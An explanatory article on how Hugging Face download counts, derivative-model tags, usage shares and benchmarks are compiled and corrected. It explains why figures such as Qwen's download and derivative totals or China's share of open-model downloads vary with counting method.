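# Downloads, derivative models, usage and benchmarks as indicators of AI capability

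## What indirect indicators are and what they are meant to show

An indirect indicator is an easily observed quantity that people take as a sign of something harder to observe. In artificial intelligence (AI), indirect indicators are usually meant to show how capable systems are or which of their abilities people want. Common indicators include how often people download a model, how many modified versions of it other developers publish, and how much text it processes for its users. Journalists, companies and government agencies cite these figures, partly because anyone can look many of them up.

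In August 2026, for example, Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, announced that they had passed 3 billion downloads and that other developers had built more than 300,000 modified versions of them. Hugging Face, which runs the main public platform for sharing AI models, had just published its own figures for the year, which showed 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) called Qwen "the world's No. 1 artificial-intelligence model" based on such totals. In *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), industry observers saw them as a sign that China's AI industry was no longer catching up and now set standards for open-source AI worldwide.

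The totals support only the conclusion that, among downloadable models, developers downloaded and built on Qwen most often. They do not establish that Qwen is better than other models in accuracy, reasoning or safety, as the trade publication Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* points out. According to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, Alibaba had claimed only second place in the world for its Qwen3.8 model and had shown no proof of that claim.

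The capability frontier is the most that any existing AI system can do, overall or on a given kind of task. A number can be good evidence of which abilities people want but poor evidence of where the frontier lies, and much of the confusion about download figures comes from treating these as the same question.

### Open-weight models, closed models and derivatives

A trained AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes a gradient from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download under some form of licence. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A bank or a hobbyist can run it on their own machines without sending their data elsewhere.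 A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner, where users send text through an app or a programming interface (API) and receive text back. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed, but Google also releases the weights of a separate line, Gemma, so a company's name alone does not show which kind of model a figure refers to.

Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

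Developers usually release models in families. A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, in several versions and sizes, where size means the number of parameters. The Qwen family has more than 460 models. The most downloaded of them range from half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, to 397 billion, which require a server full of specialised chips. A total for "Qwen" includes all the models in the family.

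Anyone who has a model's weights can change them and publish the result. The original is called the base model, and the result is called a derivative model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation distinguishes four ways of making one. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, usually for a narrower purpose such as answering legal questions. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes how the model behaves. Its author publishes only these parameters, and users load them on top of the base model. A quantized version stores the same parameters at lower numerical precision, for example 4 bits each instead of 16, which cuts the memory they need to about a quarter. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends publishing quantized versions for people with limited computing power. A merge combines the parameters of two or more models into one model.

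Derivative models take very different amounts of work to make, and readers can infer different things from them about what their makers wanted. Someone can make a quantized copy without the data or purpose that a fine-tune requires, and the copy adds no ability that the base model lacked.

Most public figures on downloads and derivatives come from the Hugging Face Hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, describes the Hub as the primary platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. By late November 2026 it held more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report. A model's download count is the number of requests that the Hub's servers receive for certain files of the model. Derivative counts come from a field in which the uploader can name the base model.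 If the uploader doesn't state whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge, the Hub infers it.

Token share, an indicator of use, is the fraction of a service's tokens (words or pieces of words) that a given model or model family processes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It tests ability directly, though it has its own faults.

### What a high count may reflect

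If one model family has twice as many derivatives as its nearest rival, its models may be more capable. They may also have more derivatives because they do one particular thing that many people want, or because they are small, cheap to run and free of legal restrictions, so developers choose them over better models that are more trouble to use.

Among open-weight models, there is some evidence that capability helps explain downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and compared their downloads with two public rankings of model quality. The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in those rankings late in 2024, and Chinese models took the lead in total downloads the following summer. The lead in quality was much smaller than the lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand find this unsurprising, since people choosing among open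 models tend to pick the best one, so a small edge can bring in most of the users. However, capability alone does not seem to explain the counts, because Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai are known for large models close to the frontier but have only a fraction of the leaders' adoption.

Demand for a particular ability can give a developer a high derivative count even if its models lack general capability. An undated table on the Hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, ranks developers by how many derivatives their models have. Black Forest Labs, whose models generate images, has 38,823, five more than Meta. Nearly all of Black Forest Labs' derivatives are adapters, which people commonly make to give an image model a certain style or subject. The same table lists 4,212 derivatives for aubmindlab, a university group in Beirut that builds Arabic language models, and 7,439 for DeepSeek, one of the best-known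 AI developers. Nobody would rank the Beirut group at more than half of DeepSeek's ability. Its count does suggest that many people wanted a model that handles Arabic, so it is useful evidence of demand.

Convenience also affects download counts. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely collects 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run, easier to build into other software and more often loaded in automated tests. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of Hugging Face's August report, gives an extreme example. The Hub recorded 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. The model cannot hold a conversation, but its total is about three quarters of what the Hub recorded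 for the whole Qwen family in 2026.

Licences also affect how widely models are used. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that, of 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face examined, 59 percent carried the Apache 2.0 licence and 22 percent the MIT licence, both of which permit commercial use and modification. None was limited to non-commercial purposes. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly explain the success of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models by saying that users liked them because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough, though not the best at everything.

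Popularity also reinforces itself. As more developers adopt a model family, Rai writes, they publish more derivatives, which attract new users. Part of this year's count may therefore result from last year's.

In Qwen's case all of these explanations are probably true to some degree, so the family's total does not show how much each one contributes. Narrower comparisons are more informative. If two models have the same size and licence but one scores higher on benchmarks, a difference in their downloads is some evidence about capability. Many derivatives of one base model that serve the same purpose are some evidence of demand.

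### Four questions to ask of any indicator

Indirect indicators differ in what they count, how soon they reflect a change, how easily someone can inflate them, and which models they leave out. Two figures with the same name sometimes differ in these ways too.

The August announcement is an example of the last problem. Alibaba reported 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives, while the Hub had counted 2.045 billion downloads for 2026 and 151,448 derivatives. China Daily attributes the difference in downloads to platforms that the Hub's figures leave out, including Alibaba's own ModelScope. It also treats the 3 billion as a cumulative total, whereas Rai presents it as the total for six months. Qwen ranks first either way, but the news reports compare Alibaba's count for Qwen with the Hub's count for Google, which gives Qwen about seven times as many downloads. Using the Hub's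 figures for both gives about five times as many. For derivatives, where the Hub counted 82,506 for Google, the ratio falls from more than three and a half to less than two. None of these figures measures the number of people using the models, because one user or automated process can generate many downloads.

Some indicators react quickly and others hardly at all. On Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. Chinese open models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, more than seven months later. Cumulative downloads change slowly because old downloads stay in the total. The AI Wire reports that no model published in 2026 had reached the Hub's 25 most downloaded by August, and that thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. Token share can move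 within weeks. Xiaomi released an open model in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27.2 percent of the tokens that Lambert and Brand recorded for leading open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

Bots and software companies' automated tests can inflate download counts unintentionally by fetching the same model repeatedly. Some inflation is deliberate. Lambert and Brand found that a jump in Qwen's share of new derivatives in June 2024 was mostly spam, which had passed a filter that removed every model with five downloads or fewer. Companies that advertise their counts have a reason to want them high. Benchmark scores may be inflated too, since developers often report their own, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can also game public leaderboards.

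Even open-weight models leave an incomplete record. People can run them on any sufficiently powerful computer, so no central source has a full picture of where they go, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds one download to the count. If it fine-tunes the model and keeps the result private, it adds no derivative. The available records are therefore partial, such as downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face or GitHub and usage figures from services like OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand report that these records correlate strongly with one another, which is some reassurance about broad trends. The rankings sometimes differ, though. For example, Qwen leads in downloads, but DeepSeek led on OpenRouter.

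### The absence of closed models

A larger gap is that download and derivative counts leave out closed models. A closed model has no public weights, so nobody can download it from the Hub or publish a derivative of it there. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the result stays on the developer's servers. A closed model with a hundred million users therefore has no downloads on the Hub.

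For example, Anthropic is not among the twenty developers ranked in *hf derivatives monthly*. OpenAI is sixth, with 16,596 derivatives, all based on models whose weights it has released rather than on the closed models behind its main products. Google is second, and none of its derivatives are based on Gemini.

This matters because the missing models are the most capable ones the public can use. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several benchmarks, and open models held the next four. The gap is modest, and an open model can do better on a single task. In a test of web page design, for example, Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰网. Still, a general advance usually appears in a closed model first. It can enter the Hub's records only after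 an open-weight developer has matched it, which Mozilla estimates takes about four months, and other developers have begun to download and modify the new model.

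## Download counts: how they are made and corrected

Download figures from the Hugging Face Hub come from logs of requests to its servers. To rank companies or countries by downloads, someone has to decide which requests count, whether one user's repeated requests count more than once, which models to compare, and whom to credit when a volunteer repackages a company's model. Analysts have made these decisions differently, and their figures for the Chinese share of downloads range from 17 to 56 percent.

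### What the Hub counts as a download

A model on the Hub is stored as a folder of files called a repository. A large model's weights often fill dozens of files, sometimes in several formats, so counting every file would turn one download into many. To avoid this, the Hub counts only requests for certain "query files" in each model's repository, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. Each request for a query file adds one download. The default query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's architecture, which most software reads before loading the weights.

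If a program loads an ordinary language model with thirty weight files, the count rises by one when the program requests config.json and, as intended, does not rise again when it requests the weights. But the count also rises by one if the program stops after reading config.json, perhaps because its user only wanted to check the model's architecture, even though it downloads no weights.

The Hub also counts both GET and HEAD requests as downloads. A GET request retrieves a file's contents, while a HEAD request retrieves only information about the file, such as its size or version. Software that already has a copy of a model commonly sends a HEAD request to check whether the copy is up to date, and each check adds to the download count.

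The counting rules depend on the software library a model is meant for. For the nemo library, the Hub counts every file ending in .nemo. GGUF, a format popular for running quantized models on personal computers, packs a whole model into one file, so the Hub counts every GGUF file. A repository often offers the same model at several levels of precision, so copying the whole repository counts as several downloads, though Hugging Face says most people take a single file. For image models that use the diffusers library, the Hub counts an index file and any weight files at the top level of the folder, because users of some graphical programs download those weight files by hand. It ignores weight files in subfolders because including them would count the same download twice.

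Developers of other libraries can propose their own rules for counting downloads. If a rule is missing or does not fit, a model can appear to have no users. One participant in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a June 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, lists earlier complaints of this kind, including that models for the mflux library showed zero downloads in April.

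Hugging Face's download figures are not de-duplicated by user, according to its *Publisher Analytics* documentation. Organisations on the company's Enterprise Plus plan can buy a log of individual requests for their own models, which includes the type of request and an anonymised user or network address. With this log, they can separate HEAD requests from real transfers and count unique downloaders. Nobody can buy the log for a competitor's models, so an outside analyst cannot tell how many of Qwen's downloads transferred any weights.

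The count also misses the use of stored copies. Lambert and Brand mention cloud services, and the same applies to desktop programs, whose users may download a model once and then run it every day.

The Hub publishes a download counter for the last 30 days, which can fall as old days drop out, and one for all time, which should only rise. The developer who began the forum thread had recorded the all-time counter regularly and found it falling. Qwen3.5-4B's total went from 19.7 million downloads on 8 June 2026 to 18.0 million on 13 June, a loss of 8.6 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell 10.4 percent over the same five days. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue the team was working on, but gave no cause. Such falls affect estimates of monthly downloads made by subtracting one total from the next, as Lambert and Brand have done for the period since August 2025.

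### Software that downloads models

Many download requests come from software running unattended. Programmers usually set up automated tests that run each time someone changes the code, a practice called continuous integration. Developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, test it with OPT-125M, a model from Meta with only 125 million parameters. These tests often start on a clean machine with no saved files, so each run may download the model again. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, gives OPT-125M as an example of a model with many downloads and hardly any actual use.

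Lambert and Brand suspect that, among the small models that such tests favour, those with unusual architectures gain the most downloads, since a test suite may use one of them to represent every current and future model with the same architecture.

Old models also gain downloads because their names tend to stay in tests and installation scripts after better models appear. Longpre and colleagues found that models from before 2023 still had a disproportionate number of downloads, which they attributed to outdated software that keeps loading them.

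It is harder to tell how much automated traffic reflects no real use. A search service that fetches a small embedding model whenever one of its servers restarts generates automated downloads, but people are using that service. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, an industry analysis, treats the steady downloads of small, old models as the best sign of real adoption, because they suggest that companies have built those models into working products. Longpre and colleagues treat much the same traffic as noise. Both are probably right about some of it, but the public count does not separate downloads that reflect real use from those that do not.

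### Four corrections

Longpre and colleagues had access to the Hub's internal records, which other analysts lack. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face. The data run from June 2020 to August 2025, and the team made four changes to the raw counts.

The corrected count includes at most one download per user, per model, per day. A test that downloads a model two hundred times in a day from one account therefore counts once for that day, while a person who downloads a model every day for a month still counts thirty times.

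They also dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total, reasoning that hardly anyone besides its developer uses such a model. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models then on the Hub, but the remaining 851,000 had 97.6 percent of all downloads.

To deal with old models in old software, *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This one-year window is the most debatable of the corrections, because it also removes people who deliberately choose an older model. One argument for it is that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to research cited in Hugging Face's spring review of the platform (2026). A revised version of the paper tests other windows. With no age limit, early text and image models such as BERT and CLIP remain prominent years after their release. With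 a six-month limit, the main trends are the same as with the one-year limit, but sharper.

The last correction concerns who gets credit for a download. When someone downloads a quantized copy of a Qwen model from a volunteer's account, the download could be credited to the volunteer or to Alibaba. For some of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues traced each derivative back through its listed parents to the original model and credited that model's developer. They followed the first parent when a merged model listed several, and credited the uploader when no parent was listed. A later section covers how reliable those listings are.

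The records include only models that were still public when the team collected them, and none of these steps can restore the others. A model that was popular in 2022 is missing from the history if its developer had already deleted it.

Correcting for repeat downloads changes which developer appears to be ahead. In Lambert and Brand's figures, which include repeat downloads, Qwen had 942 million cumulative downloads and Meta's Llama 476 million by March 2026, while DeepSeek had 128 million in January. Longpre and colleagues counted each user once a day, for models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, and found that DeepSeek had 9.6 percent of downloads and Qwen 4.6 percent. A reversal this large suggests that Qwen's total depends heavily on repeated requests for its small models, although the results are not strictly comparable because the periods differ and some Qwen downloads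 were credited to people who had repackaged its models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

### What kinds of output people download

Download counts by type of model are more direct evidence of which abilities people want. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, and had trained annotators record what each one produces. These models account for about half of all downloads. The table gives the share of downloads for each type of output, and its last column compares 2025 with all earlier years combined.

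| Output | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.4× |
| Combinations of media | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 3.4× |
| Text | 21.0% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 20.3% | 1.7× |
| Audio | 1.0% | 7.4% | 9.0% | 9.2% | 1.2× |
| Images | 0.3% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 23.0% | 1.0× |
| Text embeddings and classification | 75.2% | 28.5% | 26.9% | 22.9% | 0.7× |
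| Image embeddings | 0.2% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 6.6% | 0.5× |

Downloads of video generation models and models that produce several media grew fastest, but from almost nothing. Video models received less than 2% of downloads in 2025. Image generation models received more than ten times as many as video models, and so did models that only convert text into numbers for search or sort it into categories.

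A low share can mean either that few people want an ability or that no open-weight model yet does it well enough. In the image row, the share of image generators rose from 0.3 percent to 27.9 percent within about a year, after the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022. People already wanted pictures, but this was the first time they could download a model that made good ones. The growth in video probably also reflects both demand and supply, since capable open video models such as Alibaba's Wan 2.1 are recent.

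Text models' share of Hub downloads halved in 2023, when image models were making up more of the total and ChatGPT was becoming widely known. Some of the demand for text generation had presumably gone to closed models, which the Hub's download counts don't include.

### Model size and the Relative Adoption Metric

Most downloads go to models far too small to be near the capability frontier. The median size of a downloaded model rose only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025. The mean rose much more, from 827 million to 20.8 billion, because a minority of users with powerful hardware downloaded much larger models.

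Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, published on 14 August 2026, shows a similar pattern. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. theCUBE Research adds that the 83 percent covers only repositories that declare a parameter count. Since the strongest open-weight models all have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, a ranking by total downloads provides very little information about them.

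Part of the gap exists because developers release many more small models than large ones. Hugging Face found a much smaller gap when it compared only the ten most downloaded models in each size class. In that comparison, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had about four times as many downloads as the median model with more than 100 billion.

Lambert and Brand designed the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to compare models of different sizes and ages. It divides a model's downloads by those of a successful model of similar size at the same age:

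RAM(m,t) = D(m,t) / C₁₀(b,t)

Here D(m,t) is the number of downloads model m has t days after its release, and b is the model's size class, one of seven ranging from under 1 billion parameters to over 250 billion. The cutoff, C₁₀(b,t), is the download count of the tenth most downloaded model in that class at the same age. A model with a score of 1 has as many downloads as the tenth-placed model. Lambert and Brand calculate scores at seven ages between 7 days and a year. They chose tenth place over an average because one very popular model can raise the average for a class to about ten times the median.

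Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that Alibaba released in February 2026, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The cutoff for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters at that age was 500,000, so its score was 2.4 million divided by 500,000, or 4.8. The largest model in the same release, with 397 billion parameters, had 2.2 million downloads after 30 days, but the cutoff for its class was only about 218,000, so it scored 10.1. The two models had similar download counts, but the larger one did about twice as well relative to what models of their sizes usually achieve.

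The metric also separates launches that look alike at first. MiniMax's M2.1 fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after 90 days, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 to 9.6 over the same period. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had one of the highest scores, at 20.3 after 180 days. Qwen's lead in total downloads had hidden how well some American open models were doing among large models.

A model's early score can be a poor guide to its later downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.6 after 90 days, with 648,000 downloads, but by 23 May 2026 it had 16 million and was fourth in its class. Lambert and Brand do not explain the surge, and the metric cannot distinguish new users from a new automated process because it uses raw download counts. Dividing by a cutoff removes the advantage that small models have as a group, but it does not correct for automated downloads of a single model, such as those from a company's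 test suite that loads it every hour.

### Why the Chinese share is 17, 41 or 56 percent

Three widely cited figures for Chinese models' share of downloads come from the same platform. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives 17.1 percent, Hugging Face's spring review gives 41 percent, and Lambert and Brand's totals work out to about 56 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from which models each source counts and how it treats repeat downloads.

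Chinese models had 17.1 percent of downloads among models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, and American models had 15.8 percent. More than half of the downloads were not assigned to a country. Longpre and colleagues put 33.8 percent under unaffiliated individuals, whose nationality they did not try to establish for privacy reasons, and 23.8 percent under international or online groups. Among the downloads assigned to a country, the Chinese share is about 40 percent. The developer ranking for this period credits whoever uploaded the file. The community account of LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, has 16.4 percent, and all of its models are other developers' work in a more convenient format. A Qwen model repackaged by LM Studio is therefore not counted as Chinese.

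The same project runs a public dashboard, which keeps the one-year window but uses the Hub's public counts, which include every repeat download by the same user. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* took its 2025 figures from the dashboard: 2.7 billion downloads (44.2 percent) for China and 1.7 billion (27.9 percent) for the United States. Unaffiliated individuals had only 13.9 percent. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) also used the dashboard in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*. They explain that it differs from the study because it counts these repeats, whether the user needed the model again or was trying to raise its count.

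Repeat downloads greatly increase the total. The dashboard's figures imply about 6.1 billion downloads in 2025 alone, nearly three times the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted over more than five years after removing repeats. Organisations whose models run in automated systems gain most when repeats are counted, which may be why the Chinese and American shares both rise so much while the hobbyists' share falls.

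Hugging Face's figure of 41 percent for China covers February 2025 to February 2026, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, which gives 36.5 percent for the United States. A similar chart in Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) includes only models less than a year old, and the 41 percent figure probably does too. The two countries' combined 77.5 percent leaves 22.5 percent for individuals, online groups and all other countries. Longpre and colleagues gave individuals and online groups alone 57.6 percent. Hugging Face must therefore have either counted repeats or assigned more of the repackaged models to the original developer's country, as it did in another of its charts.

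Lambert and Brand's 56 percent is 1.15 billion Chinese downloads out of 2.04 billion. Their count excludes individuals and repackagers and compares only developers in China, the United States and Europe. It also excludes image generators and embedding models, and American developers made many of the most downloaded embedding models. Qwen is strongest in the field that remains. Starting the count in November 2023, when Chinese models had few downloads, lowers the figure. Subtracting the cumulative totals for March 2025 from those for March 2026 gives a Chinese share of 62 percent for that year. This is the fairest figure to compare with Hugging Face's 41 percent, because the two cover almost the same period.

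| Count | Models | Period | Repeat downloads | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | All types, new in the period | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | One per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Public dashboard, in The Decoder | All types, under a year old | 2025 | Included | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Probably all types, under a year old | Feb 2025 to Feb 2026 | Probably included | 41% | 36.5% |
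| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | Nov 2023 to Mar 2026 | Included | 56% | 35% |

Chinese models are ahead of American ones in every row, but the size of the lead depends on the method. Chinese downloads exceed American ones by 8 percent in the first row, 12 percent in Hugging Face's figures, and almost 60 percent in the other two rows.

People often drop these distinctions when they quote the figures. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNBC that China was winning the AI race, and it cites the 41 percent figure in support. That figure covers only downloads of open-weight models, counted in one of several reasonable ways. The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns against reading national download shares as measures of geopolitical strength.

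### Concentration, likes and agents

A small share of models receives nearly all downloads. In Hugging Face's summer figures, 1.5 percent of repositories account for 99.2 percent of downloads, and 85.6 percent of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8 percent of that group's downloads, and the top hundred had 53.4 percent. The small text-embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone had 9.1 percent.

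Some published figures on download concentration should be read with care. Hugging Face's spring review gives the 200 most downloaded models 49.6 percent of all downloads. That number appears to come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, where it is the share of the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week. The spring review also reports that about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads, compared with 85.6 percent in August. Growth of the Hub cannot explain the difference, because Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with more than 200 downloads in 2025, while the August percentage implies only about 426,000. Lifetime totals should not fall that much, so the two reports probably used different counters.

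Longpre and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all developers' download shares, to measure how concentrated downloads are among developers. The index is 1 if one developer has every download and 0.1 if ten developers have equal shares. It was highest in 2021, when Google, Meta and OpenAI dominated the platform, and fell as thousands of people began to adapt image models after 2022. It rose again in 2025, largely because of DeepSeek and Qwen. The revised study finds the same rise with the six-month window, so the rise is not a result of the choice of window.

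Users can also "like" a model on the Hub. Only one repository is among both the 25 most downloaded in 2026 and the 25 most liked. The AI Wire reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had only 5,156 likes despite its many downloads. DeepSeek's R1 is the most liked model. Large new models gain likes in the weeks after their release, while small, dependable ones are downloaded for years. Likes are therefore a better guide than downloads to which open-weight releases people find impressive, although a like takes one click and does not show that the person ran the model.

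The newest source of traffic is AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing software with little supervision. They can search the Hub and fetch models on their own. Hugging Face began to publish data on them in 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generated 67.8 percent of agent traffic in April, 6.4 percent in May and 44.4 percent in July. Nearly a quarter of July's agent traffic came from tools not yet named in the data set. These percentages are shares of agent traffic only and do not show how it compares in size with other traffic. Under the counting rule, an agent that compares ten models by reading their config.json files adds ten downloads, even if it then uses only one of them or none.

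## Derivative models: how they are counted and what they point to

Analysts often treat derivative counts as better evidence than downloads of what developers want to build on, because someone has to choose a base model and publish a changed version of it, while software can download a model many times without anyone deciding to use it. However, the counts depend on labels that uploaders supply, and a compressed copy counts as much as a model trained for months on new data. Published totals for Qwen derivatives in 2026 range from 113,000 to more than 300,000.

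### The base_model tag

Each model on the Hub can have a model card, a description page whose header has a field for the name of the base model. The Hub turns this entry into a tag, and a second tag usually gives the type of derivative. For example, a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has the tags base_model:Qwen/Qwen3-8B and base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen3-8B. Anyone can count the derivatives of Qwen3-8B by searching for these tags.

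Uploaders do not have to fill in the field, and most models have no parent listed. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found 741,419 links from a model to a parent in the records of 2.56 million models, collected on 3 February 2026. A merge has several parents and can have a link to each, so at most 29 percent of the models have a link. Some of the others have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch. The rest are derivatives whose makers left the field blank, and nobody knows how many there are.

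One missing tag can hide many derivatives. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Qwen model without tagging it as the base model, and twenty people then each release a model built on that fine-tune. Their tags lead back only to the fine-tune, so it looks like an original model with twenty derivatives, and Qwen's count is short by twenty-one.

A derivative can be counted under the wrong organisation even when its tag is accurate. In August 2026 a developer uploaded a version of Qwen3.8-27B for Qualcomm's Hexagon chips. The developer listed the base model as a copy from Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in formats easier to run or fine-tune, so a search for derivatives of Alibaba's original misses this version. Such searches probably miss many other models for the same reason. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, ranks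 Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub, after Qwen and Google.

### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Researchers can trace indirect derivatives to their origin by following the tags from each model to its parent until they reach a model that names no parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, did this to rebuild the family trees of the 1.86 million models then on the Hub. They also collected the text of the model cards, though about a third of the models had none.

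One of their trees starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models in five generations. Granite has eighteen direct derivatives: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions. The remaining 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tunes. Granite therefore has 18 derivatives if one counts only direct descendants and 146 if one counts the whole tree.

Laufer and colleagues then measured how much models in the same family resemble each other. For fine-tunes, they compared word frequencies in the models' metadata, giving rare words more weight. Models in the same family matched more closely than random pairs, and two fine-tunes of the same base model tended to match each other more closely than they matched the base model. This suggests that fine-tuners make similar changes, because random changes would make two fine-tunes differ more from each other than from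 their base model.

This comparison covers the models' descriptions, not their capabilities, so some of the resemblance probably comes from software that fills in the same template for everyone. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a base model with a thousand derivatives serves a thousand different purposes.

Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, and often only English. Among models that state any language, more than 75 percent list English. Chinese comes second with 4.4 percent, even though Chinese companies made many of the leading base models. Laufer and colleagues suggest that there is a large market for English-language products. Part of the trend may arise simply because someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English data lists only English, although the model still handles the other languages.

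Derivative models tend to carry more permissive licences than the models they are based on, such as Apache 2.0 in place of Meta's Llama 3 licence, and this sometimes conflicts with the original terms. Meta's conditions still apply to a fine-tuned Llama model, whatever licence the uploader lists. The same uploaders fill in the base_model field, so derivative counts may contain errors too.

### Why Qwen has 113,000, 151,448 or 300,000 derivatives

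Five totals for Qwen appeared during 2026, from Hugging Face and from Alibaba itself. News organisations and analysts passed some of them on.

| Published | Source | What it counts | Qwen's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Hugging Face | Derivatives of the Qwen family | Over 113,000 |
| March | Hugging Face | All models with a Qwen tag | Over 200,000 |
| August | Hugging Face, in Constellation Research | Qwen-based models | 151,448 |
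| August | Alibaba, in Rai | Derivatives, by Alibaba's own count | Over 300,000 |
| December | Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 | Models built on Qwen | Over 170,000 |

Three of Hugging Face's figures are consistent as a series. The company reported that Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or 38,000 to 45,000 in total. Subtracting that gain from 151,448 leaves 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of the year, which is close to the lower March figure. The increase from August to the end of November averages about 170 a day.

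The count of more than 200,000 uses a looser rule, which includes models with architecture tags such as "qwen3" even if they name no base model or name Unsloth's copy. In March the looser rule gave a total about 1.8 times the stricter one. If the ratio was the same in August, the looser total would have been about 268,000. Alibaba may therefore have reached its 300,000 with a similarly broad rule, perhaps adding models from its own platform.

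Comparisons with other companies also depend on how one groups their accounts. Hugging Face's summer report gives Qwen 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta and 4.7 times as many as Llama, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. Meta has published models under two accounts on the Hub. In the undated table that ranks developers by derivatives, Meta nearly ties with Black Forest Labs, but its figure there covers only the "meta" account. Adding the 14,116 derivatives from the older "facebook" account puts Meta well ahead.

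All these totals include derivatives that hardly anyone has used. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads and its base model is one of the roughly 1,500 language models they track. They leave out copies in GGUF and in MLX, a format for Apple computers, because these only repackage a model for use on personal machines. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which presents an earlier version of the data, treats more than five downloads as a sign of a meaningful fine-tune.

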